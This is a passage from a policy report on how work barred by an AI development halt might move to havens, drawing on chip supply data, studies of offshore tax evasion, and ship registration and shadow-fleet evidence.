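A company would buy new chips for a foreign site even though reusing the ones it has at home would save a lot of money. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, according to Bank of America figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

But builders install the chips last. A chip that is two years old when the company decides to leave will be four years old when a typical new building opens, and operators replace this equipment every three to six years. Power is also the scarce input. The newer chip in MUFG's comparison has nearly four times the processing performance of the older one for twice the electricity, so a site with a fixed power supply gets almost twice as much work from new chips. The halting state can also stop old chips at the port, and many developers rent their chips and have no right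 to ship them.

All this assumes that the company can buy new chips. If a chip-controlling coalition cut off the supply, only old chips would be available, and 100,000 of them sitting idle in a halting state would be very valuable to a haven. The coalition would have to guard or disable its idle hardware as well as control new production. Some of this hardware is easy to carry off. Brookings notes that smugglers can move standalone chips such as the H100, whereas the dinner-plate-sized Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

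### How long a haven could last without new supply

A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and lithography, as Sastry and colleagues stressed. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. ASML has shipped none of its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). A finished AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from idling, and a packaging process that joins the memory to the processor.

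Memory and packaging have been the scarcest of these inputs. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding other buyers, but had to wait for new factories to get more memory and packaging. Epoch AI expects processors to become scarcer too when AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process (*Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*).

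China's experience suggests that a haven would struggle to replace this chain. Huawei has state backing and a huge home market, yet Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A small state starting from nothing would do worse. These limits would protect a US-only halt less, because Chinese developers would no longer need to match American ones, and a few per cent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of chips.

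A haven's existing chips would go on working for years. Operators replace chips after three to six years mainly because better ones are on sale, and a haven that couldn't buy new chips would keep using its old ones. If 10% failed each year and none could be replaced, 59% would still work after five years.

How useful that stock remains depends on whether rivals keep building. If they do, old chips fall behind quickly. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 100,000 H100s that won Colossus 1 the record in September 2024 would amount to about a thirteenth of the record by November 2026. Under a coalition halt, though, the rivals have stopped building. Better algorithms would also let each remaining chip do more. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, the surviving 59% could do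 as much after five years as 19 times the original stock could at the start. Even a 12% annual improvement would make up for the chip failures. A small, isolated group of researchers may not achieve gains that large, but cutting off supply would not by itself make a haven's capability fade.

### Whether a leading developer could leave

When the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts, some Europeans suggested that the company should move to Europe. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, argued that it could not. Leicht calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", so persuading their engineers to relocate would not be enough. Anthropic alone had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service, while all the public supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC programme had about 57,000 AI chips in total. Leicht adds that the US government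 could, and probably would, cut a departing company off from its American data centres.

Leicht's other point is that a frontier developer needs the world's deepest capital markets because it spends so much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If it moved, it would have to reassure investors again and list on an exchange with less capital, while OpenAI went public first in New York. The sums are large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a hardware cost of $200 billion for the leading machine of 2030.

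The evidence on compute supports Leicht, because a developer that moves abroad has to leave its rented chips behind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, and Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to a competitor.

But Leicht was asking whether Anthropic could move and still keep up with its American rivals. In a US-only halt those rivals would have to stop too, so a company that moved would gain ground on them by making any progress at all. EuroHPC's 57,000 chips are far fewer than a million, but they could finish the training run described above in about eight months if they were all as fast as H100s and could work as one cluster. They are spread over several sites, so the run would take longer than that. Chinese developers would still be ahead, which matters to investors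 but less to anyone worried about a dangerous project.

Money might also be easier to find than Leicht suggests. Brookings notes that Gulf sovereign funds have already invested in AI infrastructure, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month. But that revenue depends on customers, and a state that joins the shutdown could ban its own citizens and companies from paying.

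Staff are far more mobile than data centres, and some of what they know spreads even when they don't move. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, and R1 performed about as well. Egan reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's answers or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Many possible host countries also have skilled people already. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that small countries such as Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head.

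If only the European single market halted AI development, European engineers could take jobs in California, and no company would have to move. After a US-only halt, engineers could join a foreign laboratory that already has chips, which avoids Leicht's objection. If a coalition of countries halted, engineers who moved would find few chips to work with. Any estimate of how many would go is a guess, because no government has yet made them choose.

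Leicht's argument does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an experiment, one such model, GLM 5.3, built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked offline and without human help, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It did not manage the same with Chrome. Anyone with a copy and a cabinet of chips can run such a model without hiring its developer's staff or raising money on a stock exchange.

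No state can recall those copies. A government can order a website to take the file down and punish people who use it within its borders, but it cannot find every drive that holds a copy. Unpublished weights that were stolen or secretly transferred would be just as hard to recover, although fewer people would have them at first. A halt can prevent only the developers it binds from releasing new models. If an outside developer publishes a stronger model a week after the halt begins, people in the halting states can download that as well.

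## Statistical studies of offshore finance

Money in a bank account, like a copied AI model, crosses borders as data. Governments have tried for decades to tax what their residents keep abroad, and economists have measured how those holdings changed in response. Their studies cover an international agreement with large gaps, a later one with far fewer, and a law that the United States alone imposed on foreign banks.

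### How an offshore account hides income

Owning a foreign account is generally legal, but the owner has to declare the income from it, because most countries tax their residents on worldwide income. A French bank reports its customers' interest and dividends to the French authorities, who can compare the report with the tax return. Until 2018 a Swiss bank sent them no such report, so they mostly knew what the customer chose to tell them. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that owners hid 90–95% of offshore wealth from tax authorities in 2007–08.

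An owner can further hide their identity by opening a Swiss account in the name of a company registered in, for example, Panama. Banking statistics then record the deposit as Panamanian. Johannesen and Zucman found that almost a quarter of all deposits in tax havens nominally belonged to owners in other havens, which they attributed to the widespread use of sham companies.

One uncooperative haven is enough to keep offshore tax evasion going after others agree to cooperate, because a bank can accept almost any amount of new money. In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information. Soon afterwards, secret recordings captured one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky either to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore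 or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

### The crackdown of 2009

At a summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days, all of them had promised to comply. By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

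Twelve treaties per haven left most of the world uncovered. Johannesen and Zucman counted 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories, so a complete network would have needed around 11,000 treaties. Havens could also count treaties with one another toward the twelve. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did not help the countries that were losing tax.

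Even a treaty with the right country was of limited use, because a government had to name the taxpayer and show a well-documented suspicion before it could request information. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 tax treaties, while one Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

To find out what the treaties achieved, Johannesen and Zucman obtained restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from the world's banks. The data gave the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Those 13 held about three-quarters of the deposits in all the havens that report to the bank. The study compared pairs, such as France and Switzerland, that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, using this equation:

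ln(deposits) = β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

The treaty variable is 0 before a treaty and 1 after it. The pair effect controls for anything constant about two countries, such as distance or a shared language, and the quarter effect controls for shocks that affected every country, such as the financial crisis. The estimated β was −0.116, which means a treaty reduced deposits by about 11% (1 − e^−0.116). Most of the fall came at least two quarters after the signature.

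The money that left did not return to its owners' home countries, even those that had signed more treaties. Each further treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven with which it had no treaty, but not in havens that were already covered. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%.

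When Johannesen and Zucman weighted each treaty by the importance of the haven, a treaty with a haven that held 10% of a country's offshore deposits cut the deposits there by about 14% and raised those in other havens by about 1.2%. Out of every $1,000 offshore, the haven that signed lost about $14 of its $100 and the others gained about $11 on their $900, which implies a rough leakage rate of nearly 80%. The true rate could be well above or below this, since the estimated gain narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

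Havens might have chosen to sign with countries whose deposits were already shrinking, which would make the treaties look more effective than they were. Johannesen and Zucman found that earlier growth in deposits did not predict who signed. Deposits that banks hold with other banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties either. A stricter test, which controlled for everything that changed over time in each country and in each haven, still found that deposits fell after a treaty but no longer detected a shift to other havens.

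Johannesen and Zucman describe other limits of the data. The data cover only deposits, although about 75% of the money that foreigners kept in Switzerland was in shares and bonds. They also include the deposits of companies, which had no reason to react. If households owned half the total, as seems plausible, tax evaders cut their deposits by about 22%. Sham companies make it hard to tell who owned the deposits. Some owners may also have begun to declare their money but left it abroad. Swiss records allow a partial check because they show how much of their interest EU residents chose to declare. The share was only 10–20%, and it rose no faster for residents of countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland. No similar records exist for other havens.

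### What automatic exchange changed

In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments share account information without first having to suspect anyone. Banks and other financial firms must identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and income each year to the local government, which passes the reports to the customers' home countries. More than 100 countries and territories have joined, including Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong, but the United States has not. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and most members had begun by 2018.

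Deposits in havens fell after the common reporting standard was introduced, and some of the money appears to have moved to the United States, the largest country outside the system. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, put the fall at 11.5%. They used public data from the Bank for International Settlements for the end of 2014 to the autumn of 2017, and compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries before and after each host passed its reporting law. In the working-paper version, they estimated that residents of EU and OECD countries withdrew $46 billion from the havens in the sample. Once the standard took effect, deposits in the United States were 10.9% higher than the trend in other non-havens would suggest, a gain of about $60 billion. Dividing one amount by the other would not give a leakage rate, because they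 relate to different dates and some of the American deposits may have come from places outside the sample. The data also could not show how much money returned to the depositors' home countries.

*Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2021) uses restricted data that run to the end of 2019 and separate households from companies. Household deposits in havens fell by 28.5% after both the haven and the depositor's home country had signed up, compared with 12.5% for deposits by all non-bank customers. Company deposits did not respond. The effect lasted, whereas the effect of the earlier treaties had faded. But households still moved some deposits to havens outside the system. Financial firms in havens also placed more money in banks in other havens, which may mean that owners were building longer chains of shell companies.

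Tracing money brought home from havens required records of individual people. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) used such records from Denmark's tax authority. Danish banks record transfers from abroad, so the study could compare transfers from people's own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The new standard gave nobody a reason to change the second kind. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others, and almost all of the increase came from the richest 1%.

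Boas and colleagues then estimated what became of the wealth that Danes would otherwise have kept hidden. About 40% came back to Denmark. Another 20% stayed abroad, but its owners began to declare it. Random audits suggested that the authorities could now find a further 10% if they looked. The remaining 30% was still hidden. Together these changes cut the tax lost offshore by about 70%. Denmark has a capable tax office, and a poorer country might achieve less with the same reports. However, Boas and colleagues note that later studies of France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements.

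Two changes could explain the sharp contrast with 2009. The new system covered nearly every haven, and it made detection far more likely wherever the money was. The studies cannot separate their effects, but money continued to flow to places outside the system, which suggests that coverage still mattered even after detection had improved.

### What still escapes

The standard covers financial assets but not property, so some owners of offshore wealth bought property instead. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) studied administrative records of UK property purchases by foreign companies. They used leaks such as the Panama Papers to learn where the companies' owners lived, and identified havens where more than 75% of owners came from countries that adopted the standard early. Companies from these havens bought more UK property after the standard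 was introduced. They estimate the extra investment at £16 billion to £19 billion. Scaled up to the world, this estimate implies that 24% to 27% of the money that left havens because of the standard went into property.

Other owners kept their money in the bank and relied on details of the reporting rules. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) examines leaked records of about 4,500 customers of one bank on the Isle of Man. For 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries, the duty to report fell on someone other than the bank, such as an investment adviser or a trust company. Some of these firms had only a few owners and little reason to tell the truth about them. The bank seems to have reported half of the wealth that it did have to report. Loopholes, such as an exemption for older company accounts with less than $250,000, explained a further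 32%. The bank itself therefore reported less than a tenth of the total, but accounts in a person's own name were almost always reported. These are estimates from a leak at a single bank, but they show how a system with over 100 members can miss a lot of wealth inside a member's borders.

*Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* by Boas, Collin and colleagues found a similar spread across countries. Where the data were most detailed, the reports covered between 38% and 93% of estimated offshore wealth.

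Faye and colleagues estimate that households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023, or roughly 10% of world GDP, much the same share as in 2001. They base the estimate on assets missing from countries' records. When a French resident owns American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that foreigners own the shares, but neither France nor Switzerland records an asset. Adding up the missing assets over all countries gives the size of offshore portfolios. Switzerland managed nearly half of this offshore wealth before the financial crisis and 22% in 2023. From 2001 to 2023, the American share rose from 2% to 10% and Hong Kong's from 4% to 20%.

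This does not contradict the Danish results. People keep money abroad for many reasons, including better investment services and fear of their own government, and a growing share of the owners live in middle-income countries. Wealth can also stay offshore after its owner starts paying tax on it. According to Social Europe's *Global tax evasion the good and the bad news*, the EU Tax Observatory estimated that about a quarter of offshore financial wealth still goes untaxed. The amount of wealth held abroad is therefore a poor measure of evasion, and total compute in states outside the shutdown would be an equally poor measure of how much banned AI work had moved there.

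### How one country made foreign banks comply

The United States had started earlier and acted alone. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 required foreign banks to report their American customers to the US tax authority. If a bank refused, anyone sending it certain payments from American sources had to withhold 30% as tax.

Suppose a Swiss bank held $10 billion of American shares and bonds that paid 3% a year. The penalty would take $90 million of the $300 million in annual income. The bank could avoid this by selling every American asset, but its customers wanted those assets and would have gone to a competitor. Giving up a few American tax evaders was much cheaper. Boas and colleagues report that almost all financial institutions agreed to share information. By 2018 the reports covered roughly $4 trillion, according to Bomare and Collin.

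FATCA worked because banks needed something that the United States controlled, and chips could give it similar leverage over AI projects. The United States could also use its power over payments against a company that moved its AI work abroad, if the law allowed it. But FATCA only required a bank to hand over information about a small group of customers, and the bank could keep the rest of its business. A haven that hosts a banned AI project would have to give up the project itself, so the same threat might not be enough. Some Americans also still avoided the law. Casi and colleagues cite research that found Americans moving money into property and art, which banks do not report, and giving up their citizenship more often.

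The United States sends other countries little information in exchange for what it receives. Casi and colleagues explain that it tells partner countries only the interest paid on a bank deposit, and only if the account belongs to an individual. American banks do not have to identify the people behind a company's account. In *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, Godar and Vergara (2026) estimate that Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Automatic exchange formally covers 76% of the region's offshore wealth, but only 44% if money in American banks remains largely secret. The United States did more than any other country to end bank secrecy elsewhere, yet it has become one of the main beneficiaries of secrecy, and no other state has been able to threaten it with a law like FATCA.

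### The global minimum tax

Unlike households, companies that use havens seldom need secrecy, because they can legally book profits in a subsidiary where tax is low. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

The design does not depend on the haven's consent. If a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, it has paid $50 million and is $100 million short of the minimum. The low-tax country can collect the difference itself. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if that country does not, other countries where the group operates may do so. The group pays about the same in every case, so the haven's low rate gains it nothing and the haven might as well collect the money. (The rules leave out a slice of profit that depends on local staff and equipment.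 A working data centre in a low-tax country therefore shelters more profit than an empty office does.)

The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax, and the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American groups. The wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD accepted the exemption in January 2026, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Other countries can no longer top up the tax on profits that an American group books in a third country. The country where the group books its profits may still charge its own minimum tax, and the United States still taxes American groups' foreign profits.

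A single-market halt would run into the same difficulty. Penalties on companies that train a banned model anywhere would work like the minimum tax, and could be effective against a small haven. Their use against American companies would depend on the US government tolerating them, and the EU did not get that tolerance for a 15% tax.

### Where compute differs from money

Tax evaders move their money for quite small gains. Someone who hides $1 million that earns 3% a year, in a country that taxes such income at 40%, saves $12,000 a year. People bother because moving the money costs almost nothing. An AI company under a halt could save its whole business by moving, but it would also face far higher costs. How well the financial evidence fits depends on which part of the company is leaving:

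| What moves | Time needed | How a government could notice | Limit on what a haven can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | Minutes to days | A bank reports it | Almost none |
| Weights | Minutes | Hardly at all, unless it watches the developer's own systems | None for storage, chips for use |
| Work on rented chips | As long as it takes to sign a contract | The data centre's operator reports its customers | Chips already running there |
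| A new data centre | Usually two to three years | Construction, power lines, chip orders | Chips, electricity and finance |
| Legal seat | Days to weeks | Public company registers | Almost none |

Rented compute is the closest match to a bank deposit, because the company that owns the machines knows more about the customer's activity than the customer's government does. The experience of 2009 suggests that if only some hosts turned away developers from halting states, the work would move to the other hosts, as far as their spare chips allowed. A reporting system like the one for banks could help, and fewer companies would need supervision, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Bomare and Collin's findings support placing the duty to report on whoever runs the chips, and requiring them to find out who is behind a corporate customer. If resellers had the duty instead,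 the operators of the machines might report as little as the Isle of Man bank did.

Model weights move abroad as easily as money, but a developer that brings a model home may leave a perfect copy behind. Repatriating a model is therefore not equivalent to the return of 40% of hidden wealth to Denmark, which removed the money from the havens. Better detection could still deter people from sending weights abroad.

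Physical data centres are the least like bank accounts. A large training run cannot be spread in small amounts over dozens of havens and earn the same return in each, as money can. A leakage rate near 80% therefore cannot be used to forecast the effect of a halt by a coalition that controls chips, because that halt would leave havens short of them. It is a better guide to a halt by the EU alone, since European developers could rent machines already running in the United States.

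Tax evaders moved money from deposits into property because the definition left property out. Any limit on hardware risks a similar response. A halt that covered only the leading AI chips, or only sites above a certain size, would give developers a reason to use other processors or split their work among smaller sites. They would lose some efficiency, just as the tax evaders gave up deposits for houses that are slow to sell.

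A result like Denmark's 70% would be a success for a halt meant to reduce total AI work. If the aim is to prevent a single dangerous project, the 30% that stayed hidden matters more. That wealth belonged to many people who had no reason to combine it, whereas AI developers gain by pooling their compute.

A company can move its legal seat as easily as a depositor can move money, and governments can see the move. The minimum tax makes a company's address matter less, because any of several countries can collect tax left uncollected elsewhere. An AI halt could do the same by applying to a company wherever it has engineers, machines or customers.

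## Ship registration and flags of convenience

A merchant ship is subject mainly to the law of the country where its owner registers it, and an owner who dislikes that law can usually register the ship elsewhere within days. For an AI company, the closest equivalent is moving its legal seat to another country. Shipping standards rose anyway, because ships have to call at ports, and the governments that control the busiest ports inspect the ships that arrive. Since 2022, tankers carrying Russian oil have mostly kept away from those ports, and governments have found those tankers much harder to control.

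### How a ship gets its nationality

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies. The convention does not define this link, so states often ignore the requirement, as the European Commission noted in its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1257/2013* (2025). Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and, with few exceptions, gives the flag state sole authority over it on the high seas.

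In return, Article 94 obliges the flag state to control the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. It must keep a register, send surveyors, make sure the officers are qualified and investigate serious accidents. Human Rights at Sea (2021), a British charity, argues that a state demonstrates the genuine link by exercising this control. Other states' warships normally may not board the ship on the high seas. Article 110 makes exceptions for suspected piracy, slave trading and unauthorised broadcasting (pirate radio), and for ships with no nationality.

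Open registries attracted foreign owners because they were cheap. Panama and Liberia let owners hire crews from anywhere in the world, and charged fees based on the ship's size but little or no income tax. Open registries are also convenient. American companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries from offices in Virginia, and banks readily lend against ships under either flag.

At the start of 2026, ships on Liberia's register could carry 447 million tonnes, about 18% of the world total of 2.5 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Panama's could carry 350 million (about 14%) and the Marshall Islands' 318 million (about 13%). The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. Greek owners control 397 million tonnes, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

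### How standards rose while registration stayed open

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo. France had no say over how Liberia supervised its ships, but it controlled French ports. In 1982 a group of European countries agreed in Paris to inspect visiting ships under any flag and share the results. An inspector who finds a ship unsafe can detain it until the owner repairs it.

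The members of the Paris agreement also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors have detained each flag's ships over three years. Ships under a badly rated flag face more inspections, and after repeated detentions the members can ban a ship from all their ports. Since every day in detention costs the owner money, a poor rating makes a flag less attractive.

The main shipping conventions have a rule of "no more favourable treatment", under which member states hold ships from non-member countries to the same standards as all other ships visiting their ports. A country therefore cannot exempt its ships from the standards in those ports by refusing to join. Some proposals for certifying AI developers borrow this rule.

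Insurers add to the pressure. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, whatever its flag, must prove it is insured against spills before entering a port in any country that belongs to the liability convention. Twelve mutual insurers cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and they expect a recognised inspection company to have certified the ship.

Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* found that being shut out in these ways can cancel the savings from low standards. Unions refused to handle ships whose crews were mistreated, and some countries restricted imports of goods that ships had obtained in breach of international agreements. Open registries raised their standards under this pressure. Traditional maritime states lowered theirs a little by setting up second registers with looser rules to win owners back. DeSombre describes the outcome as competition for the middle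 ground rather than the bottom.

Recent inspection records fit that account. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, scores flags on 19 criteria, including port inspections and the treaties each state has ratified. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan. Panama had earlier slipped to the Paris grey list. Lloyd's List reported that it removed sanctioned tankers from its register and set age limits. It then screened new ships more strictly and checked risky ones before they reached European ports. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama returned to the white list but lost about 5% of its tonnage in the process. A registry in a race to the bottom would not give up business to protect its rating.

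Port inspection works less well when inspectors don't insist on compliance. The EU requires large ships that call at its ports, whatever their flag, to carry a list of the hazardous materials on board. Between 2021 and 2023, 45% of the ships that inspectors checked for this list broke the rules, and most of those had no certificate, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)52* (2025).

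### Changing flag before the scrapyard

The owner of a ship on its last voyage no longer has to worry about how future ports will treat it. Since 31 December 2018, the EU has required owners of large ships under its members' flags to scrap them only at yards it has approved for safety and environmental protection. In 2023, yards in South Asia, many of which break up ships on open beaches, offered over €500 per tonne of the ship's own weight, compared with €280–340 in Turkey and €84–102 in the EU. A South Asian yard can pay over €1.5 million more for an average ship than a European one.

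The rule applies according to a ship's flag, so an owner can escape it by changing the flag. Typically the owner sells the ship to a "cash buyer", a dealer in old ships, who registers it in a country such as Palau, Comoros or St Kitts and Nevis and sends it to be scrapped on a beach. The European Commission counted 324 ships scrapped between 2013 and 2023 that had left an EU flag less than a year earlier. In each year from 2013 to 2022, between 27% and 53% of the ships that had an EU flag a year before scrapping no longer had one when they were scrapped.

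The Commission also traced where ships ended up if they had flown an EU flag a year before scrapping:

| Year | Ships scrapped at approved yards | Ships scrapped elsewhere | Approved yards' share of ships | Approved yards' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 30 | 33% | 13% |
| 2020 | 36 | 33 | 52% | 45% |
| 2021 | 35 | 29 | 55% | 25% |
| 2022 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 46% |
| 2023 | 25 | 4 | 86% | 79% |

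Over the five years, 108 of 243 ships (44%) avoided the approved yards. These ships were on average about two and a half times as heavy as those that complied, which makes sense because the price gap grows with weight while the paperwork costs about the same. An AI halt would probably lose its largest projects first if the gain from moving abroad similarly grew with project size.

Official compliance was nevertheless almost perfect, because the figure covered only ships that still had an EU flag when they were scrapped, and nearly all of those went to approved yards. A government could make the same mistake about an AI halt by counting only the companies still under its jurisdiction.

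The episode is a seriously flawed natural experiment because an older EU rule already prohibited sending ships to South Asian yards, and owners were avoiding it in the same way long before 2019. The figures show how many ships escaped, but not how many changed flag because of the new rule. The later improvement is also hard to interpret. The EU approved more yards, especially in Turkey, and some owners wanted to protect their reputations. But the numbers are small, and the weight of ships scrapped worldwide was 72% lower in 2023 than in 2013.

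The Commission anticipated the problem and in 2012 proposed penalties for a ship's previous owner if the ship lost its EU flag and went to an unapproved yard within six months of being sold. Some member states objected, and the final law left the penalties out. In 2025 the Commission raised two other options. One would require a recycling licence for every ship that calls at an EU port, whatever its flag. The other would place the duty on the ship's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately profits from it.

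Identifying that owner can be difficult. Vuillemey, in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (2020), found that shipping firms increasingly put each ship in a separate company and kept the legal owner apart from the real one, which limits what claimants can recover from the group. An AI developer could do the same with a foreign data centre.

Under EU waste law, some courts treat a ship as waste from the moment its owner decides to scrap it, according to the Norwegian law firm Thommessen. If the ship is in EU waters at that moment, the EU's limits on exporting waste apply, even if the ship keeps trading for a while before it is scrapped. A halting state could similarly make its rule apply from the day a company decides to move a banned project, while the staff and weights are still within its jurisdiction.

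### The tankers that carry Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. The measure relied on the dominance of Western insurers. Traders responded by buying old tankers, now known as the shadow fleet, many of which would otherwise have been scrapped. They insured the ships elsewhere and sailed them between Russia and buyers such as India and China, without calling at Western ports.

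By December 2026 Britain had sanctioned 655 shadow-fleet ships and the EU 677, and experts thought there were hundreds more, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. The two lists overlap, so their sum would overstate the number of ships sanctioned.

After sanctions led reputable registries to remove these ships, some owners invented registrations. Fraudsters set up websites that sell certificates in a country's name without its knowledge. When one country issues a warning, they switch to another. Even the landlocked Kyrgyz Republic has had to disown ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had identified 529 falsely flagged ships by April 2026 and 587 by November, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated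 Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). These totals cover ships in every trade, not just Russian oil.

A false flag is risky because a ship without a valid nationality loses its protection from boarding. In the first half of 2026, authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters. The number of shadow-fleet ships under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, summarised in The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. If most of the 13 tankers came from that group, a falsely flagged tanker had more than a one-in-ten chance of being detained within six months, which was evidently enough to change owners' behaviour.

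But many of the ships kept operating under a different flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register, 93 of them already under sanctions. The *Boracay*, which France intercepted in September 2025, was out of service for two months and reappeared in January as the *Phoenix*, with a Russian flag. Such a ship has a real nationality, so a warship can no longer board it as stateless, and the flag state may defend it. Russia sent a fighter jet in May 2025 when Estonia's navy tried to divert a suspected shadow-fleet tanker, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026).

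Even a successful boarding may achieve little. On 1 December 2026 Spanish sailors on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no valid flag, and let it sail on. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a warship to check a ship's nationality but does not by itself allow anyone to seize the ship for breaking sanctions. Britain seized the *Smyrtos* in June, but five months later the ship was still anchored off the south coast of England with 113,000 tonnes of crude on board, and the government had not announced a date for moving it.

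Russia's oil trade has become less efficient but has not stopped. Schuler (2026) reports in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* that the British government estimates about 200 ships have stopped trading or had to anchor. That is fewer than a third of the ships on either sanctions list. Tankers loaded 28% less oil in the year after Britain sanctioned them. Other ships probably carried some of the oil these tankers no longer loaded, so Russia's exports probably fell by less. In October 2026 sanctioned tankers still carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude.

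Legal scholars disagree about how much further governments may go. *From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* distinguishes states that cannot control their ships from states that knowingly shelter illegal ones, and argues that other countries may refuse to recognise the second group's flags. A ship without a recognised flag would be open to boarding. A similar power would suit a halting state facing a haven that registered AI companies and deliberately ignored what they did, but an AI company's machines are usually on the haven's own soil, where the power to board ships on the high seas does not apply.

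### Data centres at sea

An AI company could put its machines on a ship. The engineering is feasible, at least near land. In 2021 the American company Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data centre on a barge in the port of Stockton, California. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, part of a Turkish group that operates floating power stations, agreed to develop a 20 to 73 megawatt data centre on a converted ship, with a target date of 2027.

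A ship in port, or within 12 nautical miles of the coast, is in the coastal state's territory and subject to its law. Out to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state also controls fixed installations built for economic purposes. Beyond that, the flag state would have almost sole authority over a ship, and a country that had not joined the shutdown could register a data centre ship much as Liberia registers tankers.

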